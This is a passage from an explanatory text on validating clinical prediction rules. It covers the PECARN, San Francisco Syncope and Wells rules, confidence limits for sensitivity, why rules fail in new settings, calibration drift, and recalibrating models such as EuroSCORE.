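| Head, two and over | 14,352 | 170 | 168 | 6,017 | 2 |

The two children whom the rule missed stayed in hospital for observation, and neither needed brain surgery.

The fifth column is easy to misread. Among children under two, 2,940 is the number the rule cleared, and 100% is its negative predictive value. The US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD), which funded the study, misreported both figures in a summary. *Prediction strategies may reduce inappropriate CT scans for children and youth* describes the 2,940 as the children under two who had no significant brain injury, and credits the rule with identifying 100% of them. That would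 mean the rule made no errors of either kind, but 5,605 of the children under two had no such injury. The summary makes the same mistake with the 3,488 and the 6,017.

When the analysis included every enrolled child, the rules cleared 52% of uninjured infants, 42% of uninjured older children and 47% of children without a treated abdominal injury. The 42% for older children is lower than the 58% in the original study. That rule was about as safe as before, but it would have spared fewer children a scan.

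Ugalde and colleagues had set two pass marks for each rule: a sensitivity of at least 95%, and a negative predictive value whose lower confidence limit was above 99.5%. All three rules passed. The second mark is less strict than it sounds, because these injuries are so rare that clearing every infant would have given a negative predictive value of 99.3%. The first mark applies to the estimate alone, with no allowance for its uncertainty. With 42 injured infants, a rule could miss two and still pass, and a rule with a true sensitivity of only 90% would pass about one time in five.

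The study was a temporal and geographic validation. It was hardly a domain validation, because the team used the original enrolment criteria and worked only in dedicated children's emergency departments, with no community or rural hospitals. Two of its leaders, James Holmes and Nathan Kuppermann, had also led the derivation of the rules. Collins and colleagues prefer independent investigators, though setting the pass marks in advance and publishing them leaves less room for wishful analysis.

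### What 42 out of 42 proves

If a rule's true sensitivity is s, the chance that it catches all of n injured children is s multiplied by itself n times. A rule that misses one injury in twenty has a 12% chance of catching 42 out of 42, so a perfect score doesn't rule it out. The exact 95% confidence interval starts at the sensitivity for which a perfect score would have a chance of only 2.5%:

lower limit = 0.025^(1/n)

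| Injured children, all caught | Lower limit for sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 13 | 75.3% |
| 25 | 86.3% |
| 42 | 91.6% |
| 145 | 97.5% |
| 368 | 99.0% |

The infants' rule could therefore still miss one important brain injury in twelve, and the abdominal rule one treated injury in forty. The rule for older children has a higher lower limit than the infants' rule, even though it missed two injuries and the infants' rule missed none. Its interval is narrower, from 95.8% to 99.9%, because it was tested on more injuries (170).

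Holmes and colleagues put the lower limits for the two perfect scores slightly higher, at 93.1% and 98.0%. These figures match the formula with 0.05 in place of 0.025, which puts the whole 5% risk of error at the lower end because sensitivity can't exceed 100%. Either convention is defensible, but comparing the new 93.1% with the 86.3% from 2009, which uses the stricter convention, overstates the progress.

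The protocol set a target of 55 injured children per rule and projected 57 under the age of two. Even 57 injured infants would have raised the limit only to about 94%. Reaching 99% would take 368 injured infants with none missed, which at this study's injury rate means enrolling nearly 50,000 infants.

Combining studies gives a more precise estimate of a rule's sensitivity. The infants' rule caught 25 out of 25 in 2009, and the *Italian guidelines on the assessment and management of pediatric head injury* list another study, at one American and one Italian hospital, where it caught 6 out of 6. With the 42, that makes 73 out of 73, which gives a lower limit of 95% for the sensitivity. But adding the results assumes that the rule is equally sensitive in all these places.

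At the other extreme, a small Hong Kong study by Tsang, Fung and colleagues (2026), *Validation of PECARN as a clinical decision rule for CT imaging*, applied the abdominal rule to one hospital's records from 2000 to 2024. The rule caught all 13 children with important injuries. The formula puts the lower limit for sensitivity at 75%, and Tsang and colleagues put it at 61%. They also report a specificity of 97%, against 42.5% in the original study, but they don't believe it. Doctors probably didn't write down mild bruises or a single bout of vomiting, so some children with findings appeared in the records to have none. The 97% also leaves out 13 children whom the rule flagged but who never had an abdominal scan. A simple count of PECARN validations would give this study the same weight as the one by Holmes and colleagues.

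### Is a model ever "validated"?

A confidence interval of this kind describes patients like those in the study. It doesn't account for the chance that the next hospital is different. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model's performance must vary, because patients and the ways doctors measure findings and outcomes differ from place to place and change over time. One good external validation therefore shows only how the model performed in a particular setting at a particular time.

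They also object to the usual standards for calling a model validated. One requires a c-statistic above 0.7 or 0.8, which ignores calibration. Another requires the confidence interval from the new study to include the c-statistic from the derivation study. Small studies have wide intervals, so they meet this standard more easily even though they provide less evidence.

Researchers tested the Wang model, which predicts death in hospital from COVID-19, on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries.

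| | Average | 95% prediction interval | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| c-statistic | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.87 | 1 |
| O:E ratio | 0.65 | 0.23 to 1.89 | 1 |
| Calibration slope | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.66 | 1 |

A prediction interval is the range in which performance should fall in a new setting. For the Wang model, a hospital where the predicted risks add up to 100 deaths might see anywhere from 23 to 189 deaths. The model's average c-statistic of 0.77 looks respectable, but a hospital considering the model can't count on achieving that average.

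In its simplest form, the interval is

average ± 1.96 × √(τ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the average and τ is the standard deviation of the true performance between settings. More studies shrink SE but leave τ where it is. van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, estimated τ from 469 models with at least one external validation each, and found that the c-statistic typically varies by about 0.05. Suppose each validation of a model also has a standard error of 0.03 from its limited number of patients. The margins around the average c-statistic are then:

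| Number of validations | Confidence interval for the average | Prediction interval for a new setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 0.11 | ± 0.15 |
| 4 | ± 0.06 | ± 0.11 |
| 25 | ± 0.02 | ± 0.10 |
| 100 | ± 0.01 | ± 0.10 |

After 25 validations, researchers know a model's average performance very well, but further studies barely narrow the range of performance to expect at the next hospital. A model that averages 0.70 will perform poorly at some hospitals (0.60) and well at others (0.80).

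The title of the paper by Van Calster and colleagues claims more than this, though. Taken literally, it applies to everything medicine knows from experience, since no number of trials guarantees that a drug will work in the next hospital either. They concede that good results from tens of varied locations would be "important and reassuring". Applying the formula for sensitivity to hospitals instead of patients gives a rough idea of how reassuring. A rule that has done acceptably in all of 20 hospitals could still fail in up to about one hospital in six, and one that has done so in all of 100 could fail in up to about one in 28.

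That calculation assumes that the hospitals tested are a fair sample of those that will use the rule, and they probably aren't. Collins and colleagues expect publication bias, because researchers have little reason to publish a poor result for their own model and journals have little interest in validation studies of any kind. Past results also can't account for future changes in patients or treatment.

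Many validations together can still show how well a model performs on average and how much its performance varies. They can also provide firmer evidence that a model has a fault than that it works well. For example, the whole prediction interval for the Wang model's calibration slope is below 1, so its predictions are almost certainly too extreme at any hospital that uses it.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend a local validation before any hospital adopts a model. This is sound advice for common outcomes, but local validation may be impossible for rare ones. A department that sees 1,000 infants with head injuries a year would find about seven important brain injuries. Even if the rule caught all seven, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would extend down to 59%. Such a department has to rely mostly on evidence from elsewhere, so it matters a lot whether that evidence comes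 from similar departments.

### Checking stability before an external test

Enrolling patients for the PECARN validation took almost five years, so researchers would like to know beforehand whether a rule is worth validating. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance for children* (Kornblith, Singh and colleagues, 2022) proposes a check that uses only the derivation data. Making a rule involves many judgment calls, such as which algorithm to use. The rule is unstable if other reasonable choices would have led to a very different rule, or to one that does much worse on patients held back for testing.

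Researchers split the original 12,044 children in the PECARN abdominal rule study into 7,985 for development and 4,059 for internal validation, rebuilt the rule with several other algorithms, and compared sensitivities.

| | Development | Internal validation |
|---|---|---|
| Original PECARN rule | 98% | 94% |
| RuleFit (a weighted set of rules) | 95% | 97% |
| Bayesian rule list | 89% | 90% |
| CART rule list | 94% | 91% |
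| CART decision tree | 95% | 84% |
| Iterative random forest | 98% | 71% |

The random forest appeared to perform best on the development data, with a specificity of 70% against 43% for the original rule. On the children held back for testing, it missed about 20 of 70 injuries. The comparison somewhat favors the original rule, because the PECARN team derived it from all the children, including those Kornblith and colleagues later held back.

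They also tested which findings mattered regardless of the algorithm. They randomly shuffled the values of one finding among the children and measured how much worse the predictions became. Three of the rule's seven findings mattered across algorithms: signs of injury on the abdominal wall, a low coma score and abdominal tenderness.

The rule was next tested on data from 2,188 children at 14 other trauma centres. The three stable findings alone identified 60 of the 62 children with treated injuries. The full rule identified the same 60, so the other four findings added only false alarms. In the original data, however, the three findings identified 186 injured children and the other four identified 11 more, leaving six missed. Kornblith and colleagues considered the sensitivity without those four findings unacceptably low.

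The outside data could hardly have tested the four extra findings anyway, because the first three missed only two injured children. In the original data, the extra findings caught 11 of the 17 children whom the first three missed. At that rate, they would miss both of two such children about one time in eight.

The stability check predicted how the rebuilt rules would rank on the outside data, which is encouraging, but this is one case with a handful of rules. The outside data also had weaknesses, including that patients weren't enrolled consecutively and were followed up only through medical records. Kornblith and colleagues say the check can't replace external validation. They recommended a prospective test of the full seven-finding rule, and Holmes and colleagues ran one, with the result of 145 out of 145.

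Stability also bears on how to read an external validation. The usual confidence interval treats the model as fixed and reflects only the size of the test sample. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, point out that a different sample of derivation patients would have produced a different model. They split the uncertainty in two:

total variance = variance due to the model + variance due to the test sample

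In their example, with the same model and test patients, the model's share was 12% for the Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted risk and outcome) and 78% for the calibration slope. Someone who cared mainly about the slope would gain little from testing more patients and a lot from deriving the model again on a larger sample.

A doctor with a finished rule may reasonably care only about that rule, not the rules other samples might have produced. The usual interval is the right one for that doctor. The wider interval is for people deciding whether to trust the research behind a rule, or what to fund next.

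### How many models ever get tested?

Most published models never get an external test. Alpers and Westphal searched for papers from 2025 that developed or tested a clinical prediction model, and found that 604 of 4,354 abstracts (13.9%) described an external validation. That was the highest share since their count began in 2001. A keyword search of abstracts will miss some validations, but some papers that seem to include one don't. Of 90 such papers from 2021, about a fifth only discussed doing one in future. Many AI models also lack an external test. *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (2026) reviewed 1,063 studies, of which 45% had internal validation only. Just 51 combined prospective data with an external or temporal validation.

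Those surveys count papers, so they can miss tests that someone else runs later. Arshi, Cowley and colleagues (2025) looked for these later tests in *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models*. They took a random sample of 109 papers from 1995 to 2020 that had developed regression models in any field of medicine, and searched everything that had cited them by early 2022. Only 25 had an external validation, either in the original paper or afterwards, so 77% had none. Some of the models were still recent, but the estimated chance of a later validation within ten years was only 16%. Papers that presented the finished model, for instance as a formula or a points score, were about four times as likely to get one, which makes sense, since other researchers need the full model to test it.

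Doctors have used some models that had not been externally validated. Arshi and colleagues also asked the developers whether anyone was using their models. Of the 34 who answered, 17 said that doctors had used their model in practice, and four of those 17 models had been externally validated.

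## Why do rules fail in new places and populations?

Researchers have tested the San Francisco Syncope Rule, which helps doctors decide who can go home after fainting, far more often than most rules. Its sensitivity was 96% in the study that derived it and 98% when the same team tested it again, but only 74% at a hospital in New York. Researchers' explanations for the drop include several of the most common reasons why rules fail in new settings.

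### The San Francisco Syncope Rule

Syncope is a brief loss of consciousness followed by a full recovery. The cause is often harmless, but some patients have a dangerous heart rhythm, a clot in the lung or internal bleeding, so doctors admit many people to be safe. The rule's authors derived it in 2004 from 684 emergency visits, 79 of which led to a serious outcome such as death, a heart attack, a stroke or an arrhythmia (an abnormal heart rhythm). The rule flags anyone with at least one of five findings:

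- a history of congestive heart failure
- a hematocrit (the share of the blood made up of red cells) below 30%
- an abnormal ECG, meaning new changes or any rhythm other than the normal one
- shortness of breath
- a systolic blood pressure below 90 on arrival

The team had started with 50 candidate findings and had fewer than two serious outcomes per candidate, so there was a danger of overfitting. In the derivation data, the rule had a specificity of 62%.

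Quinn, McDermott and colleagues then tested the rule on 791 further visits in the same city (*Prospective validation of the San Francisco Syncope Rule*, 2006). JournalFeed's *Validation of the San Francisco Syncope Rule* reports that in 53 visits, patients had a serious outcome that doctors had not already found in the emergency department. The rule caught 98% of these (95% confidence interval 89% to 100%), with a specificity of 56%.

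In *Failure to validate the San Francisco Syncope Rule* (2008), Birnbaum, Esses and colleagues applied the rule to 713 adults at Montefiore Medical Center in New York, most of them African American or Hispanic. The rule missed 16 of 61 serious outcomes, a sensitivity of 74% (confidence interval 61% to 84%). This interval doesn't overlap the earlier one, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

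Dachs, Darby-Stewart and Graber (2009), in *Is the San Francisco Syncope Rule Reliable?*, list a death, eight arrhythmias, three strokes and a bleed around the brain among the outcomes the rule missed. They also point out that the hospital's doctors, who decided whom to admit without using the rule, missed none of the 61 serious outcomes. But the doctors admitted 86% of the patients. By that figure, they sent home only about 15% of the patients with no serious outcome, while the rule would have cleared 57%.

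In two other tests, the rule's sensitivity was 89% in Los Angeles and 90% in Australia. Pooling twelve studies with 5,316 patients, including the original one, gives an average sensitivity of 87% and a 95% prediction interval from 55% to 98%. A hospital that adopts the rule could therefore match San Francisco's result or find that the rule misses nearly half of the serious outcomes.

### Was ethnicity the reason?

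The New York study differed from the San Francisco studies in more than its patients' race and ethnicity, so its results don't establish that the rule works less well for African American and Hispanic patients. It included only adults, while the San Francisco studies included children. Its doctors admitted 86% of patients, compared with 59% in San Francisco. It may also have counted arrhythmias differently, which matters a great deal for this rule.

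An arrhythmia can be both a finding and an outcome here. Suppose a patient's first ECG is normal, but the bedside monitor shows an arrhythmia an hour later. The rule flags this patient if researchers count the monitor as part of the ECG finding, but if they use only the first ECG, the arrhythmia becomes a serious outcome that the rule missed. The rule's developers later explained that the monitor should count, but by then other teams had published their tests. In one of the twelve studies, counting the monitor would have raised the sensitivity from 90% to 96%. In another, of patients aged 65 or over, 17 of the 23 missed outcomes were arrhythmias.

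The specificities fit this explanation. They were almost the same in San Francisco (56%) and New York (57%), so the five findings were about as common in both places among patients without a serious outcome. The results differed among patients who did have one, which is where a change in how researchers classify arrhythmias would show up.

Arrhythmias can't explain the whole drop. Even if the monitor had shown all eight of the missed arrhythmias in New York, the rule would have caught 53 of 61 serious outcomes, or 87%. That equals the pooled average but is well short of 98%.

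The definition of an abnormal ECG also differed in every published study, according to *Risk stratification of adult emergency department syncope patients*, the protocol for a later syncope study. None of the validation studies applied the San Francisco rule exactly as first written, so in effect each team tested a slightly different rule. An earlier pooled analysis tested whether study design, ECG definition or who read the ECGs explained the differences in results. It found no statistically significant effect, but with so few studies it would have had difficulty detecting one. The arrhythmia explanation is the best available, but it is unproven.

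Showing that ethnicity matters would require comparing patients of different backgrounds within one hospital, where the same doctors examine them and the researchers count everything the same way. It would also require a much larger number of serious outcomes. If 60 outcomes were split evenly between two groups, and the rule truly caught 90% in one group and 75% in the other, a study would probably miss the difference.

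Even a real difference would need an explanation, because ethnicity is not one of the rule's five findings and could affect its performance only indirectly. *A Narrative Review of Syncope Decision Rules* suggests one. The rule counts a history of heart failure only if a doctor has diagnosed it, and people without health insurance are more likely to have undiagnosed heart disease. The rule would then underestimate risk for uninsured patients of any ethnicity. A separate rule for Hispanic patients would be a poor remedy, and the review argues instead for a bedside ultrasound of the heart.

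### Five causes and their signs

When a rule performs badly somewhere, an auditor has to work out what has changed since the derivation study. Each of the usual causes shows up differently in the data.

| Cause | What has changed | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Case mix | Which patients come | Patients with the same findings have the same risk as before, but there are more or fewer of them |
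| Measurement of findings | How doctors ask, examine or test | A finding is much commoner with some examiners than with others who see similar patients |
| Definition of the outcome | What researchers count | Performance recovers when they recount with the original definition |
| Missing records | What doctors write down, and whom researchers can trace | Findings are far rarer than in the derivation study, or results swing with the assumptions about missing patients |
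| Change over time | Patients, treatments and tests | Predicted and observed numbers drift apart year by year |

Two or three of these can act at once, as they probably did in New York.

### Case mix

A change in case mix can make a model look worse even if its risk estimates are correct. In the earlier example of 100 patients with sore wrists, model A was right about the risk in every group. If a family doctor uses the same model but the 20 high-risk patients go straight to hospital, the doctor sees only the other 80, of whom four have a fracture.

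| | All 100 patients | The family doctor's 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in the low group, predicted and actual | 2% | 2% |
| Risk in the middle group, predicted and actual | 10% | 10% |
| c-statistic | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Sensitivity at a 5% threshold | 90% | 75% |
| Specificity at a 5% threshold | 54% | 64% |

The predicted risks are as accurate as before. The c-statistic falls because the remaining patients are more alike, which makes them harder to rank. Sensitivity falls because the patients whose fractures are easiest to catch have gone elsewhere. An auditor who looked only at these two measures would blame the model, and would have to check calibration too to see that only the patients had changed.

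Van Calster and colleagues describe a study that separated this effect from other causes. When researchers tested 104 models for heart and circulatory disease on new patients, the median c-statistic fell from 0.76 to 0.64. After they adjusted for differences between the patients, it was 0.68. About a third of the loss therefore came from the new patients being more alike, and the rest had some other cause. This is plausible because the new data came from clinical trials, which tend to select similar patients.

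Case mix is also the usual explanation for what happened when doctors moved the Wells rule for leg clots from hospitals to primary care. The rule adds a point for each of several findings, such as a swollen leg or active cancer, and subtracts two points if another diagnosis is at least as likely as a clot. Doctors can skip the ultrasound scan if the score is low and a D-dimer test, which checks the blood for clot fragments, is negative. This had worked well in hospital studies.

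*Wells Clinical Prediction Rule for DVT in Primary Care* (Lin, 2006) summarizes a 2005 test of the rule by Oudega and colleagues. They followed 1,295 consecutive adults with leg symptoms at 110 Dutch primary care practices and sent them all for an ultrasound. Of the patients who scored 0 or less, 12% had a clot, more than in the hospital studies. Among those who also had a normal D-dimer result, 2.9% had a clot, which Oudega and colleagues considered too high. Lowering the threshold to −1 would have halved the missed clots but sent more people for scans.

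In the table above, patients with low scores had a higher risk in primary care than in hospital. A simple change in case mix probably doesn't explain this, because having more low scorers would not by itself change their risk. Either the patients differed in some way that the score leaves out, or family doctors scored them differently.

A later Dutch study, *Comparing the Diagnostic Performance of 2 Clinical Decision Rules* (van der Velde, Toll and colleagues, 2011), did not find the same problem. It used data on 1,002 patients from more than 300 family doctors. The Wells rule and D-dimer test together cleared 447 of them, of whom seven (1.6%) had a clot or a related complication within three months.

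The earlier 2.9% must be a share of the patients cleared, although both Lin and the 2011 paper describe it as a share of the patients with clots. Van der Velde and colleagues regard their own result as better, but as a share of the patients with clots, their result would be 7 of 136, or 5%, which is worse than 2.9%.

Chance could explain the improvement, since the confidence interval for the 1.6% runs from 0.7% to 3.3%. The studies also differed in ways that favoured the later one. Oudega's team scanned everyone, but most patients cleared in the later study never had a scan, so a small clot that dissolved unnoticed would not have counted. The later study also used a different D-dimer test and included everyone a family doctor suspected of having a clot, while most earlier studies had included only patients the doctor thought needed a scan.

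The move to primary care looks like less of a problem in a larger dataset. *Exclusion of deep vein thrombosis using the Wells rule*, an example in the reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, pooled 13 studies of 10,002 patients with suspected leg clots. Among patients with a low score and a negative D-dimer test, 1.2% had a clot, and results were similar in hospitals and primary care. But the estimated risk was almost twice as high in patients with cancer, even though the rule already gives them a point for it. An audit that compared only hospitals with family practices would have missed the higher risk in patients with cancer.

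### How doctors measure the findings

The Wells rule's biggest weight, the two points it subtracts for a likely alternative diagnosis, depends on a doctor's opinion. A patient with a swollen calf, a tender vein and fluid under the skin of one leg has three points before this item is scored. A doctor who suspects a clot sends the patient for a scan. A doctor who thinks a skin infection is at least as likely subtracts two points, and can send the patient home if the D-dimer test is negative. Family doctors rarely see a clot, so they may judge this item differently from specialists. In the 2011 study, the researchers scored the item for them, based on whether the doctor had picked another diagnosis from a list of nine.

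Nobody seems to have measured how much of the 2005 result came from this item, but there are figures for a related rule, the Wells score for clots in the lung. One of its items is whether another diagnosis is less likely than a clot. Van Calster and colleagues cite studies in which doctors' agreement on this item had a kappa of only 0.50, low enough that the Ottawa team would have dropped it. For the score as a whole, kappa was 0.38 in one study and 0.47 in another.

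Questions that seem factual can have the same problem. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study in which 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals examined 2,407 women with ovarian tumours. The share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20%, depending on the clinician. After the researchers adjusted for tumour type, about a fifth of the variation was still due to which clinician had asked. Their survey of the clinicians found that those with high rates had asked more thoroughly, and that people disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy.

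An auditor can check whether examiners or hospitals measure differently by counting how often each one records each finding. A large gap doesn't prove that they do, because their patients may differ, but it shows where to investigate.

More careful measurement can also make a rule perform worse. Suppose the doctors in a derivation study recorded vomiting only when a child had vomited several times. The rule would give vomiting a lot of weight, because in those records it indicated a fairly bad injury. At a hospital that records every bout, the rule would give the same weight to a single one and overestimate the child's risk.

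### How researchers define the outcome

A rule's sensitivity depends on which outcome it has to catch. *External validation of the Scandinavian guidelines* tested a guideline for children's head injuries on about 19,000 children in Australia and New Zealand, and reported how it performed on three outcomes in the same children.

| Outcome | Children with it | Caught by the guideline | Sensitivity |
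|---|---|---|---|
| Brain surgery | 32 | 32 | 100% |
| Clinically important brain injury | 183 | 179 | 97.8% |
| Any brain injury on a CT scan | 276 | 262 | 95% |

Minor injuries cause fewer symptoms, so rules catch fewer of them, and most rules were never supposed to catch them all.

The effect can be larger than this. Wickbom, Thornberg and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of predictive tools for management of paediatric mild TBI*, compared seven rules and guidelines in 3,012 children with head injuries in Sweden and Norway. They report that the PECARN rule for children aged two and over had a sensitivity of 74%. In the test by Holmes and colleagues, the same rule detected 168 of 170 important injuries (99%).

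Part of the gap arises because Wickbom and colleagues counted significant findings on a CT scan, such as a small bleed or a fracture at the base of the skull, even if the injury was too minor for PECARN's definition of the outcome. They also applied the rule for older children to children of every age, which contributed to the 74%. Of the seven children that rule missed, five were under two, and the infants' rule would have caught all five.

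| What researchers count | Caught | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| CT findings, with the older children's rule applied to everyone | 20 of 27 | 74% |
| CT findings, with each child judged by the rule for their age | 25 of 27 | 93% |
| PECARN's own outcome, with each child judged by the rule for their age | 5 of 6 | 83% |

The last two rows include too few injuries to distinguish a good rule from a mediocre one. For 25 of 27, the 95% confidence interval runs from 76% to 99%. The number of injuries found on CT also depends on which children were scanned. Only 7% had a scan, so any injuries that doctors didn't look for in the others were not counted.

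The comparison did find one worrying miss. A girl of 25 months fell backwards onto a wooden bench and needed surgery for a skull fracture that a doctor could feel. Only PECARN's infants' rule includes that sign, and it would have flagged her if she had been two months younger. A doctor who felt the fracture would surely have ordered a scan whatever the rule said, but Wickbom and colleagues reasonably ask whether a strict age limit is wise.

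The Scandinavian guideline was the only one to identify all 27 children with CT findings. It also had the lowest specificity, at 42%, and would have sent 59% of the children for a scan or observation. Johan Undén, who co-wrote the paper, had also helped write that guideline.

Timing is part of the definition too. The protocol for the later syncope study criticizes earlier teams for deriving their rules partly from patients whose serious problem was obvious in the emergency department. A rule can easily catch such patients. Suppose 100 patients have a serious outcome, and it is obvious in 50 of them. If the rule flags all 50 of those patients and 40 of the other 50, its sensitivity is 90%. At a hospital that uses the rule only for patients whose diagnosis is unclear, its sensitivity will be 80%.

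The evidence that this happened with the San Francisco rule is mixed. In 2006, Quinn and colleagues left out the obvious outcomes, and the rule's sensitivity went up slightly. Three other studies compared how the rule did in all patients with how it did in those who had no evident cause for fainting. It did worse in the second group in two studies and better in the third.

If the data are detailed enough, an auditor can often test whether a changed outcome definition caused the drop in a rule's sensitivity by recounting the cases under the original definition. If sensitivity returns to its old level, the changed definition was the cause. Otherwise, the auditor has to look for another cause.

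### Missing records

In a small Hong Kong test by Tsang and colleagues, PECARN's abdominal rule had an implausibly high specificity of 97.2%, up from 42.5% in the original study. The rule flagged 38 of the 483 children (8%) and cleared 420, while in the test by Holmes and colleagues it cleared fewer than half. When a rule suddenly clears almost everyone, it is a strong sign that something is wrong with the data.

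Missing scans and incomplete records explain little of this. Including the flagged children who never had an abdominal scan lowers the specificity only to 94.4%. Another 25 children had incomplete records, and even if the rule had flagged all of them, the specificity would have been 89%.

Tsang and colleagues blame minor signs that doctors didn't record. But that could be the whole explanation only if the records omitted every finding for about nine in ten of the uninjured children who had any. The mix of patients probably contributed too. The hospital's registry covered blunt injuries in general, so it may well have included children with a broken arm and no blow to the abdomen, whom the rule would correctly clear.

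The gaps did not reduce the rule's sensitivity, probably because doctors took fuller notes on the 13 children with important injuries, all of whom needed surgery or another procedure. When doctors take fuller notes on sick patients than on healthy ones, a rule looks better than it is. An auditor can check for this by comparing how often each finding appears in the records with how often it appeared in the derivation study, where doctors had to answer every question.

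Studies can be missing patients' outcomes as well as their findings. In the twelve syncope studies, researchers lost track of up to 19% of patients. The researchers studying people aged 65 or over calculated that the rule's sensitivity could be anywhere from 34% to 90%, depending on what had happened to the missing patients. A single sensitivity figure from such a study means very little, but any audit with missing patients can repeat this simple calculation.

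### Change over time

A rule can also fail in the hospital where it was derived, just because years pass. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, measured this in US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. Using admissions from 2003, they built seven models to predict which patients would develop a sudden kidney injury in hospital, each with a different statistical method. They then tested the models on admissions from each of the next nine years.

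The models kept ranking patients about as well as before, with c-statistics of around 0.75, but their predicted risks became too high. Over the period, the share of patients with a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model that kept predicting 7.7% on average would have an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.8. Patients also became older, and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer. In Britain and Ireland, the risks predicted by EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying after heart surgery, also became too high.

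The regression models increasingly overestimated risk, while the errors of the random forest and the neural network stayed small. In *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis (2017) also examined models that predict death within 30 days of admission, and tried to separate the causes of drift. In every model, overestimates grew as the event rate fell. Changes in how strongly particular findings predicted kidney injury affected some methods more than others. In the models of death, changes in case mix did less damage to the random forest, the neural network and one form of regression that keeps its weights small. These results come from a single hospital system, so they don't show that machine learning models drift less in general.

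An auditor who checks only the c-statistic will miss this kind of failure. Plotting the observed-to-expected ratio for each year will reveal it, and repeating the plot for patients with a particular finding can show whether the error affects everyone or mainly those patients. Not all drift matters in practice. Researchers who followed models for delirium and sepsis found that calibration had shifted but net benefit had not changed.

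A successful model can also cause its own drift, as Van Calster and colleagues explain. Suppose a model correctly gives a group of patients a 20% risk of kidney injury. Their doctors respond by stopping a drug that harms the kidneys, and only 10% of the patients are injured. The model now appears to overestimate the risk by a factor of two. If the hospital lowers the prediction to 10%, doctors may leave these patients on the drug, and the risk will go back up to 20%.

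## How is a rule corrected for a subgroup it misjudges?

A hospital whose model misjudges some of its patients can adjust the model instead of replacing it. Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022), in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, reviewed 70 guidance papers and found a consensus that researchers should first try to adjust a reasonable existing model. Starting again wastes the findings of earlier studies and adds to the many similar models already available. Breast cancer alone has about 60 prognostic models, most of which use the same predictors.

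Statisticians call such adjustments updating. Write the model's score, on the log-odds scale, as

Z = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

where the x's are the patient's findings and the b's are their weights. Researchers can then change a little of the model or a lot of it.

| Step | New score | Numbers to estimate | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the intercept | a′ + Z | 1 | Risks that are too extreme or too timid |
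| Rescale all weights | a′ + b′ × Z | 2 | A finding that has too much weight compared with the others |
| Re-estimate some weights | Z with new weights for those findings | 1 per weight, plus the intercept | Risk factors the model leaves out |
| Add predictors | Any of the above, plus new terms | 1 more per new term | Causes nobody recorded |
| Start again | A new formula | All of them | A shortage of data |

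The first two steps recalibrate the rule, which does not change its c-statistic. Researchers took the fourth step with PREDICT, a tool that estimates survival after breast cancer surgery, when they added tumour markers such as HER2.

Recalibration needs only a model's predicted risk, so a hospital can recalibrate a neural network as easily as a points score. Re-estimating some of a network's weights is much harder, because no single weight corresponds to a finding such as age. Binuya and colleagues found no guidance on updating models of that kind.

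### Shifting EuroSCORE

EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model whose predicted risks became too high over time, is a good candidate for the lowest step. Van Calster and colleagues report on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6% and the death rate had fallen to 2.8%. The model's c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so it still ranked patients well.

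The shift is roughly the difference between the log-odds of the two averages:

ln(0.028 / 0.972) − ln(0.076 / 0.924) = −3.55 + 2.50 = −1.05

Adding −1.05 to a patient's log-odds multiplies the odds by 0.35. A predicted risk of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. The correction lowers those odds to 0.0875, a risk of about 8%. Likewise, a risk of 5% becomes 1.8%, and a risk of 50% becomes 26%.

This is an approximation because it treats every patient as having the average risk. Suppose nine in ten patients have a predicted risk of 3% and the tenth has one of 49%, which also averages 7.6%. A shift of −1.05 lowers their average to 3.5%, which is still too high. They need a shift of about −1.3, which changes the 20% to 6%. Whenever patients' risks vary, the true shift is larger than this approximation gives. A hospital with the individual records would compute the shift that makes the predicted deaths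 add up to the actual number.

A shift also goes out of date. At the start of the period, the same calculation gives a shift of −0.33. A hospital that applied that shift and never updated it would have been predicting mortality of about 5.6% by the end, twice the actual rate. Hickey and colleagues, who did the original analysis, found that the model's failure to adjust for falling baseline risk had considerably affected its calibration. The mix of operations also changed, with simple bypass grafts falling from 67.5% to 51.2% of the total. A single shift for all patients can be right on average but still wrong for both bypass and valve patients.

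According to the review *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*, EuroSCORE overestimated mortality most in high-risk patients. A wrong intercept alone could explain this, because an intercept correction that lowers a 20% risk by 12 percentage points lowers a 5% risk by only 3. If the error in high-risk patients was larger than a wrong intercept would explain, the weights needed rescaling as well. EuroSCORE's developers replaced the model with EuroSCORE II in 2012.

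Other researchers have since refitted the replacement, EuroSCORE II, on 45,016 Dutch bypass operations (*Refitting EuroSCORE II for 120-day mortality*, 2026). When tested on 16,374 Swedish operations, the refitted model had better calibration and discrimination than EuroSCORE II. The large Dutch dataset also allowed the researchers to try an interaction between age and sex, but this improved the model only marginally.

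### How far to go

With less data, a bigger correction can easily make a model worse. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, propose a way of choosing:

1. Re-estimate every weight on the new patients and test whether this fits significantly better than the original model. If not, keep the original.
2. Test whether it fits significantly better than a new intercept alone. If not, change only the intercept.
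3. Test whether it fits significantly better than a new intercept and a rescaling. If not, recalibrate. If so, use the new weights.

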